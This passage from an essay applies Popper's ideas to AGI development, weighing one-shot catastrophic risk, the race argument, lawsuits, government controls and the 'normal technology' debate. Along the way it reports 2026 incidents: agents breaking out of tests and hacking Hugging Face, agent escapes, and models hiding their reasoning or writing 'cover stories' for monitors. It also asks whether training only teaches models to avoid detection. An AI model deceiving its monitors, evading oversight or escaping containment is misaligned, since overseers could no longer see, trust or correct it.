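All this assumes that people will still be around to correct the mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned that assumption in "Existential Risks" (2002), a paper about disasters that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that trial and error can't work for such risks because nobody can learn from the first error. People have to foresee these dangers and act before experiencing them.

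Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, they argue as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable AI with aims its makers didn't intend could kill everyone.
2. Developers can test their methods of control only on AI systems that are too weak to do so.
3. The first system strong enough to succeed will be in a situation that no earlier system has faced, so tests on weaker ones may not show how it will behave.
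4. The methods therefore have to work on the first real attempt.

They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but conditions in space differ from those in the test chamber, and after launch nobody can reach the probe to repair it.

If this is right, iterative deployment fails when it matters most, however well it has worked before. Correcting a thousand mistakes in weak systems would not show that a mistake in a powerful one could be corrected. The objection doesn't favour the Utopian planner, who has even less experience to go on. Popper's method still gives some guidance, because a reformer who follows it would avoid a step whose failure would leave no one able to try again.

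Defenders of gradual release reply that smaller failures will come first and people will learn from them, because most disasters have precursors and an AI just capable enough to try something dangerous will probably be bad at it. The events of 2026 support this reply. OpenAI's agents breached internal systems during testing and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The failure was serious, but everyone survived it, and a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said it began a broader shift in how the laboratories think about scaling up safely. Releasing weak systems, which Soares predicted in 2023 wouldn't help much, has at least produced warnings more detailed than a theorist could have supplied, and developers have acted on some of them.

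The dispute therefore depends on the third premise, that weaker systems may not show how stronger ones will behave. OpenAI accepts a mild version of this premise. In its 2025 post, the company calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Unlike a space probe, an AI model may also respond to being tested. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating it.

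Suppose a laboratory catches its models breaking rules a hundred times in the spring, trains them not to, and catches them five times in the autumn. The training may have removed the tendency, or it may have taught the models to avoid detection. The laboratory can't tell which from the count, and it has an interest in believing the first. Popper's benevolent dictator is in a similar position, because he can't tell from hearing few complaints whether people have few to make.

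Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion is still too confident. Their argument depends on a fairly sharp line between systems that can't destroy us and systems that can. The failures of 2026 suggest that damage increases gradually as models become more capable, and people have so far recovered each time. But this objection holds only while developers can see, understand and fix failures before they build something stronger. Anthropic took seven months to find one of its failures. Pachocki, who has seen more of these models than almost anyone, believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

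## Who decides whether AGI is built, and can others refuse?

If Pachocki doubts that any laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at full speed, we can also ask who decided that laboratories should build AGI at all. Laboratories often reply that nobody did, because AGI is coming anyway and they can only help it go well. If they are right, Popper's objection about control does not apply, because nobody made a decision that others could contest.

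### "Coming regardless"

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives a careful version of this reply. It describes Anthropic's work as a calculated bet. "If powerful AI is coming regardless", the company would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than leave the field to developers who care less about safety. Amodei is less guarded, writing that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

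This sounds like historicism, the belief that history follows a course people can predict. It also resembles the historicist view of what politics is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marx thought that once we know where society is heading, the remaining task is to lessen the "birth pangs". A laboratory that treats AGI as inevitable and offers to make its arrival safer has taken on the same task.

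But the laboratories' leaders seldom appeal to a law of history. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei attributed the development of AI to market forces and allowed that the risks might derail it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. He also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but adds, in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. An orthodox Marxist could not have made a similar offer about the revolution, because he thought it was bound to happen. When Amodei says "inevitable", he seems to mean that others would build powerful AI if Anthropic didn't, a claim that evidence about competitors can support or undermine.

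### Predicting what people will know

Popper thought he could refute historicism by logic alone, since nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. He found this short argument convincing but admitted that it wasn't a proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, quotes his description of the proof he worked out separately, which covers any scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine". In outline, it runs as follows:

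1. A predictor reaches its results by working them out, which takes time.
2. To predict on Monday a result that it will reach on Friday, it would have to finish Friday's work on Monday.
3. It would then already have the result, so it wouldn't have predicted a future one.
4. A society of predictors who share their work is a larger predictor with the same limit.
5. So no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, or the parts of its history that depend on that knowledge.

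The argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but not expecting the discovery by a certain date. Voters can be confident on Monday that they will know the winner of an election by Wednesday. In 1990 biologists planned to sequence the human genome within 15 years, and they succeeded because they knew roughly what the work involved and the main difficulty was how much of it there was.

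If laboratories can reach AGI by doing more of what they already do, most of the necessary knowledge exists and the genome is a fair comparison. If they need an idea that nobody has had yet, a forecaster is guessing when somebody will have it. Popper's argument therefore shows that a forecaster who is sure of the date must also be sure that no unknown idea is needed, but it can't rule out AGI in 2028.

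### Laws, trends and a date for AGI

Popper also accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. A law holds whenever its conditions are met. In his example, a thread that can carry only one pound will break under two. A trend belongs to one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the circumstances that produced it. Marx observed a trend towards the accumulation of machinery and other means of production, but Popper wouldn't have expected it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. In extracts reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, he says historicists confuse the two because they can't imagine conditions under which their favourite trends would disappear.

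The rise in airliner speeds, for example, depended on cheap fuel and people's tolerance of noise as well as on engineering. Cruising speed nearly tripled between the mid-1930s and the late 1950s, and an engineer in 1960 could reasonably have expected supersonic travel for everyone. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, but it was expensive and loud, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Ordinary airliners are no faster today than in 1960.

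Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By "Minimal AGI" he means an agent that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks that people typically can. In April and May of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Assuming the milestone in its survey is reached this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

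Much of the gap comes from the milestones. The institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation where AI lagged could delay the date by years. A system could match an ordinary office worker but not a very good barrister. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which might have shortened some of its estimates. On the other hand, Legg helped to found one of the companies trying to build AGI, and people who work on a project tend to be optimistic about when they will finish it.

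Neither forecast is a prophecy in Popper's sense, because a historicist wouldn't allow a 35 per cent chance that a prophecy is wrong. Legg also stated a condition in a blog post at the end of 2011, where he gave a distribution for human-level AI with a mean of 2028, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened.

Popper expressly allowed forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of the software tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. A forecaster can extend that trend to say when models will complete month-long tasks, provided that money, chips, electricity and new ideas keep arriving as they have. If the trend changes, the forecaster can look for the condition that failed. Defenders of Marx have made a similar point. As Mises Wire notes, if Marx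 described tendencies that aren't inevitable, Popper was wrong to call him a historicist. This defence works for AI forecasters who state their conditions, but not for those who leave them out when they talk to investors or ministers.

A conditional forecast escapes the charge of historicism, but it can't support the laboratories' reply. Popper distinguished prophecy, such as a warning that a typhoon is coming, from technological prediction, such as advice on how to build a shelter that will withstand it. People can only prepare for the typhoon, but they can decide whether to build the shelter. A forecast of AGI from trends in computing power is closer to technological prediction, because it describes what laboratories will achieve if they choose to keep building. A laboratory that cites the forecast as its reason for continuing is therefore arguing in a circle, since the forecast already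 assumes that laboratories will continue.

*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places talk of the Singularity's likelihood on the border between technological prediction and prophecy. The Singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer foresee what follows. Talk of its likelihood resembles technological prediction because people would have to build the machines, and resembles prophecy because the idea assumes that our powers of reasoning have limits. The paper concludes that imagining life among such machines calls for more scepticism about how well we understand our own history than even Popper allowed.

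This suggests that forecasts become less reliable when they extend beyond the arrival of AGI. When Amodei expects AI to speed up medicine tenfold, he is forecasting discoveries by minds he describes as better than ours. He can't know whether a safe way to double the human lifespan exists. Popper's argument is stronger against his forecast than against Legg's date.

### The race argument

Without a law of history, the reply has to rest on competition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". More fully, the race argument is this:

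1. Several organisations are able to build AGI.
2. If one of them stops, the others will build it almost as soon.
3. Some of the others would take less care or would serve worse governments.
4. So a careful laboratory that stops does no good and may do harm.

The first premise has become truer partly because people believed the argument. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they helped found OpenAI. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to show that a more careful laboratory could compete. Whatever good these companies have done, each gave everyone else another competitor. This is close to Popper's moral complaint about historicism, that people who call an outcome inevitable help bring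 it about.

Some evidence supports the second premise. After Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, so a complete halt might gain more time.

However, the estimate is a poor guide to what one laboratory can achieve by influencing the others. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei called in September for slower progress. By the end of November, Altman was publishing his own proposal for limits. These are only statements, and none of the companies has stopped. But a leading laboratory can change what its rivals are willing to consider, so restraint is not useless.

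A laboratory may gain little by slowing down alone, but laboratories that slow down together may face legal action unless a government permits or requires it. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development and says paying subscribers may have suffered. Agreements between rivals to hold back a product are suspect under competition law, usually for good reason.

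Suppose ten factories discharge waste into a river, and the waste from any eight would kill the fish. Each owner can truthfully say that closing his factory alone wouldn't save the fish. It doesn't follow that the fish were doomed or that the owners aren't responsible. The usual remedy is one rule for all ten. Similarly, the race argument gives a laboratory a reason not to stop alone, but no reason to oppose a rule that would also bind its rivals. Anyone who sincerely believes the argument should ask for such a rule. Amodei does ask for legislation, though not for a halt. Foreign rivals are a harder case because an American law can't bind a laboratory in China.

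Competition refutes part of Popper's charge. He expected a Utopian project to need strong central rule by a few, but nobody rules over the laboratories. They have no common plan, and they criticise one another in public. If one company's model is unreliable, its rivals will soon point that out, and customers who dislike a model can switch to another.

But customers can only choose between the products on offer. They can leave a laboratory over high prices or frequent errors, but doing so speeds up the race. Nobody can express a wish for slower progress by switching subscriptions. Quartz reports that Amodei calls the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", and that word describes the situation better than "plan" does. The citizens of Popper's redesigned state knew whom to blame, but when each of five companies can point to the other four, people who object to the whole enterprise have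 nobody to complain to. Competition thus means that the laboratories are not carrying out central planning, but it doesn't give the people affected any more say.

### Who benefits from talk of inevitability?

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, goes further in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine. He argues that the inevitability of superintelligence is manufactured and serves the people building it. He writes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us".

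O'Sullivan describes how such a belief can make itself true. Investors put money into AGI because it seems near, researchers join the laboratories because that is where the future seems to be, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research then lack money and people, which makes AGI look like the only possible future. O'Sullivan notes that experts have been promising since the mid-20th century that human-level AI is about 20 years away. He thinks this forecast is useful because it justifies immediate investment while delaying any judgment of whether it was right. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

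A belief can be both convenient and true. Oil companies profit from the belief that people will need fuel next winter, and people will need it. O'Sullivan's history of failed forecasts gave fair reason for doubt. In 1965, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. But Legg's predicted date for AGI has barely moved since 2011, and in that time AI models have gone from struggling to label photographs to helping Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. O'Sullivan's view that warnings about future AI distract from real harm is also much less convincing now, because in 2026 AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

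Events have also made it hard to see the warnings as a strategy for power, because the warnings have given senators reasons to restrict what the laboratories sell. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in a later *Behind the Curtain* column, report that his post drew 142 million views and that politicians of both parties called for action. Ted Cruz, one of the Senate's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, said that guardrails were needed. VandeHei and Allen also report that the laboratories were panicking and feared losing control of the politics altogether.

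This answer counters O'Sullivan's suspicion of talk about danger, but not his suspicion of talk about inevitability. The two have different effects, though he treats them as a single story. People who think AI is dangerous and that governments could stop it tend to want governments to stop it. If they think nobody can stop it, they are more likely to hope that the most careful company wins. The claim of inevitability therefore helps the laboratories, even if the leaders who make it are sincere. O'Sullivan is right that it discourages people from asking whether anyone should build AGI.

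### Who can object, and with what effect?

In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board. He explained that if he weren't involved, he would ask why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him.

Later efforts were more modest. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The same year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a small model on the result. About half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's own. In 2025 OpenAI compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people in several countries, and changed some of the rules.

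These experiments were worthwhile, and few companies ask outsiders to help write their rules. But in each experiment the company chose the question, picked the participants and decided what to do with the answers. The question was always how a model should behave, and none of the participants could vote on whether the company should build AGI, or how soon.

Anthropic's surveys of August 2026 show why the omission matters. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), the company reported that 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The employees may well be better forecasters, since they see models before anyone else. But Popper relied on people to judge evils they already suffer. Most Americans can't judge a change they don't expect,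 so they have little reason to object until it has happened.

Employees have much more influence than the public. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Altman, over doubts about his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the episode was about profit, not saving humanity, which is unfair to employees who believed the board had made a mistake. Still, it showed that a formal power to refuse has little effect when the staff and the main investor want to continue. It also showed that staff can overrule the board, so a mass refusal by engineers might be the quickest way to stop a laboratory. But the engineers are unusually hopeful about AI, and many of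 them own shares.

People outside the companies can ask a court to stop them. On November 12, 2026, four non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the escape of hundreds of OpenAI's agents in July, which the company discovered only days later. One of the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful is developing AGI or superintelligence at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue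 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

The plaintiffs ask the court directly whether anyone may build AGI, a question left out of the public-input experiments. No court had ruled on it when they filed, and they may not get an answer. California's unfair competition law was written for deceptive advertisements and dishonest business practices, and since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property. A judge could dismiss the case for lack of such a loss without considering AGI. These plaintiffs accuse the laboratories of recklessly going ahead, while those in September's antitrust suit accuse them of illegally holding back. Courts are good at deciding whether a company has broken an existing rule, but people disagree about what the rule should be here.

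The American government has already shown that it can block advanced AI models. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

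These events are evidence that a laboratory can be stopped. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Congress is that slow, but these events show that the Commerce Department can act faster.

Popper would have liked an elected government to have this power, but would have disliked how officials used it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Citizens therefore can't tell what standard a model has to meet, whether it was applied fairly, or whom to blame if officials approve a dangerous model. The controls cover releases, so a laboratory can avoid them by training a stronger model and keeping it for its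 own research, and that may be how it builds AGI.

The laboratories hear far more complaints than the benevolent dictator Popper imagined, who hears too few. Critics denounce them in newspapers, in Congress and on social media, their own employees resign in public, and Anthropic pays for surveys that show how few people share its expectations. But the laboratories don't have to act on these complaints unless a government, a court, their customers or their staff can make them.

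Karpf asks who should set the pace of AI, and answers that it shouldn't be Amodei. Popper thought "who should rule?" was the wrong question, because every ruler makes mistakes. He asked instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers couldn't do too much damage. By that standard, whether Amodei or a federal official is in charge matters less than whether somebody independent can see what they are doing and overrule them. At present each can overrule the other to some extent, but the public can't see enough to overrule either except at an election. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms, after which they stressed the need for regulation, may turn out to be the most effective objection so far.

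OpenAI's mission statement says AGI should benefit all of humanity, but most people can't vote in American elections. Foreign governments can refuse a product, as Italy did when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. The refusal worked, and OpenAI added privacy controls and an age check to get back in. But Italy was objecting to how a chatbot handled personal data, which OpenAI could fix for one country. If Italy objected to AGI itself, it could block the product but would still have to trade with, compete against and defend itself from countries that used it.

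## Will society adopt AI piece by piece whatever the laboratories intend?

A country may be unable to stop others from building AGI, but its hospitals, courts and firms still decide what to do with it. If they adopt AI slowly, one use at a time, they may be able to correct mistakes along the way, even if a laboratory's leaders hope to change everything at once. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for expecting gradual adoption in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

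They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, though both transformed society, so calling AI normal doesn't imply that it is unimportant. They object to forecasts, both hopeful and fearful, that picture AI as something like a new species that will soon act for itself. They describe today's AI as a tool and predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades. They also argue that people can and should keep control of it, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

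The prescription doesn't follow from the prediction, since AI could spread slowly and still be hard to control. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't treat the prediction as inevitable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that human choices could produce radically different futures, including ones they think unlikely, a claim that a historicist could not make.

### From a new model to a changed hospital

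Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which talk of "AI progress" treats as one thing. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a decision by a person or organisation to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and people change their organisations, laws and habits to suit it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and gave each stage its own measure and causes of delay.

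| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps professionals | Models can do a task before they can do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People have to learn to use it, and to use it safely |
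| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Their main example of delay for the sake of safety is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold the tool as an early warning for doctors, and it looked accurate in internal tests. Researchers at the University of Michigan applied it to data from about 30,000 patients. It missed roughly two thirds of the cases, according to Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021), and swamped doctors with false alerts. In a later study, Michigan researchers gave the tool only data from before patients were tested or treated, and its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The tool had apparently been picking up signs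 that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor infer that where errors are dangerous, institutions will adopt complex AI slowly, and regulators will make sure they do. Their own example, a tool used in hospitals, partly contradicts them. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the tool since 2017. The Food and Drug Administration didn't have to review it first, and nobody had a formal system for monitoring how well it worked at different sites. Many hospitals therefore adopted the tool quickly and learned years later that it was poor. The case is better evidence that AI is hard to use well than that cautious institutions keep bad AI out.

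The argument about organisations has stronger historical support. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by installing it in buildings laid out for older machinery. The gains came after they rearranged whole factories around the production line, retrained their workers and gave them more freedom, changes they could learn to make only by trying.

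Developers face a similar delay when an AI system has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing and could safely expand road tests only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to repeat this process sector by sector, partly because much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down.

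They also doubt that AI will at any point do most paid work, as AGI would under the definition in OpenAI's Charter. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks machines can't yet do, so the list of economically valuable tasks keeps changing. They expect more and more jobs to consist of instructing AI systems and checking their work.

### Slow adoption and piecemeal reform

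If all this is right, a utopian aim could still have piecemeal effects. A court can allow AI to translate documents but not to recommend sentences, and can stop using it if the translations are poor. Nobody needs to know in advance how a whole society with AGI would work, because people find out a little at a time. Whether Altman or Amodei had a grander result in mind would not matter much.

But slow change is not necessarily piecemeal reform in Popper's sense. If a thousand firms each buy a chatbot for their own reasons, they have no shared aim and nobody checks the overall result, even if adoption takes twenty years.

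Gradual adoption does not always reveal the harm a technology does, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can usually trace the fault, and the maker suffers for it. Cruise, a robotaxi company, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Social media companies also use AI, to choose what people see, and critics blame them for many social ills. People joined these services voluntarily and over years, yet research on the harms is still inconclusive and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to collect evidence of how people use AI, require reports of failures and protect whistleblowers. These measures would give someone the job of looking for mistakes, which slow adoption alone does not do.

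In his 2026 review for Jotwell, the law professor Paul Ohm says he likes the phrase "normal technology" because it puts the burden of proof on those who say that the coming decades will be unlike anything before. But he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and say too little about the few investors and companies that stand to profit. This matters for the test of control because a school, a bank and a hospital may each decide carefully to adopt AI and all end up with the same company's model. An update to that model would then change all three overnight without any of them choosing it.

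### The 2026 revision

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new non-profit research group with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. They also say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress towards it, whereas the 2025 essay gave it a few sentences. They now call for "dramatic institutional change".

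Kapoor and colleagues sort other people's views by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable model and a social result. Many AI chief executives recognise AI's power but neglect the obstacles, which Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinism. Their example is the prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. They put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same camp, because these critics also expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, and so look for safety mainly in slowing AI's progress. The opposite camp treats existing professions, rules and organisations as fixed and insists that technology fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues fault this camp for resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and for supporting bans on legal advice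 from AI.

The grouping is useful but a little unfair to both Amodei and the critics who want a halt. Amodei allowed for slow experiments and clinical trials in his prediction, but he disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about how much such obstacles matter. The critics are determinists only in believing that superintelligence, once built, would determine what happens to society. They think people can choose not to build it, so they aren't historicists.

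A programme of dramatic institutional change can still be piecemeal, since Popper set no limit on how far a piecemeal reform might eventually go. Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and a defender of existing institutions answers that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that answer but ask whether drug testing could be faster, for instance by simulating part of it on computers. A regulator could meet Popper's standard for piecemeal reform by permitting this for one class of drugs, running ordinary trials alongside it for several years and comparing the results.

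Two features of the programme would have worried Popper. First, a reformer who looks for "bottlenecks" begins with the benefits a technology could bring and asks which institutions stand in the way, and can easily forget that some delays exist because of earlier mistakes. The United States, for example, tightened its rules on drug testing in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries. Second, Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability in a turbulent period, but if schools, courts and drug regulators all have to change within the same few years, little will stay stable, and it will be hard to tell what each reform did. Their programme therefore becomes harder to carry out piecemeal as AI improves faster.

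### "Profoundly abnormal"

The most detailed reply to the original essay was the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The project's members also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander helped to write both.

Alexander's group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, although the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion just types in a question. One study found that 76 per cent of the doctors it covered had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The group says AI can spread this way because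 it is general and somewhat like a person, so people can consult it as they would a junior colleague.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that diffusion depends on how many people use a product, for how long and for what, not on how many have access to it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on a given day. Surveys of doctors' use of AI also include harmless tasks such as transcribing notes. In one by the American Medical Association, about 12 per cent of doctors said in 2024 that they used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

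They are right that headline figures exaggerate, but the objection weakens the hope of piecemeal correction more than the forecast of slow change. A hospital can evaluate and withdraw a tool it bought, but it can't easily evaluate what its doctors ask a chatbot on their own phones, and may not know they are using one. If individuals adopt AI without their institutions, the people who are supposed to check the change may be unable to do so, even if it is slow.

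Alexander's group next argues that the only adopters that really matter are the laboratories, the government and the armed forces. Laboratories use their own newest models at once, with little regulation and plenty of skill. If those models automate AI research, it won't matter that hospitals are decades behind. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. The exclusion is honest, but it leaves out the armed forces, whose mistakes are perhaps the hardest to reverse.

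The group also questions the supposed speed limits. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars took two decades only because AI learns inefficiently from experience, and future AI may learn better. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years teenagers have already spent learning how the world moves. Still, nobody has shown that AI must keep learning at its current rate. Other delays would remain however fast AI learned. Testing a drug's effects over five years would still take five years, and a parliament that consults the public would still have to give people time to respond.

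Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea, since people who use AI share in its abilities. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because human performance is already close to the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that the point about shared abilities is true only by definition, because it credits every improvement in AI to the person using it. The essay cites Garry Kasparov, who lost to a chess computer in 1997 and then promoted teams of one person and one computer. These teams beat computers alone for some years, but by about 2013, according to the essay, the person had nothing left to add.

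Levent Alpöge's description of being outpaced near the end of his proof suggests that parts of mathematics may go the same way. The two specific predictions are still open. On forecasting, the LessWrong essay cites a Forecasting Research Institute extrapolation that has language models matching superforecasters by mid-2027. On persuasion, it cites an experiment in which GPT-4 won most debates against people when given personal details about them. However, losing an argument does a person much less harm than acting against their own interests.

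The essay's central objection is that slow adoption would not make AI "normal". It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right about the labour market of 2035. But it argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work, and that a technology that imitates thought could take fifty years to spread and still change human life more than electricity did. This seems correct and is a good reason to dislike the word "normal". The objection matters less to a Popperian, who can accept a very large eventual change if people can notice and reverse mistakes along the way.

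The disagreement matters most on the question of control. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when laboratories develop it, so society has many chances to intervene. They would rely on monitoring, limited permissions and ordinary computer security, and worry less about whether a model has the right aims. Alexander's group compares this to defending against a foreign intelligence service with a good password. Such measures work against ordinary criminals, but spy agencies also have to make sure their own staff are loyal.

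Events have weakened the premise about deployment. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and no hospital, bank or ministry had adopted them. Piecemeal adoption offers no protection against a model that causes harm before anyone has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor can rightly reply that better security at the companies attacked would have helped, but those companies had no part in deciding to run the test.

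### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of their opponents. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and written the first draft. Of their eleven points of agreement, the first two clarify the dispute most. They agree that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI", and that strong AGI won't be one if someone develops and deploys it within ten years. By strong AGI they mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

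Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long experience of the real world and can't emerge from a laboratory alone. The *AI 2027* forecasters instead expect automated AI research to produce it, and gave median dates between 2030 and 2035.

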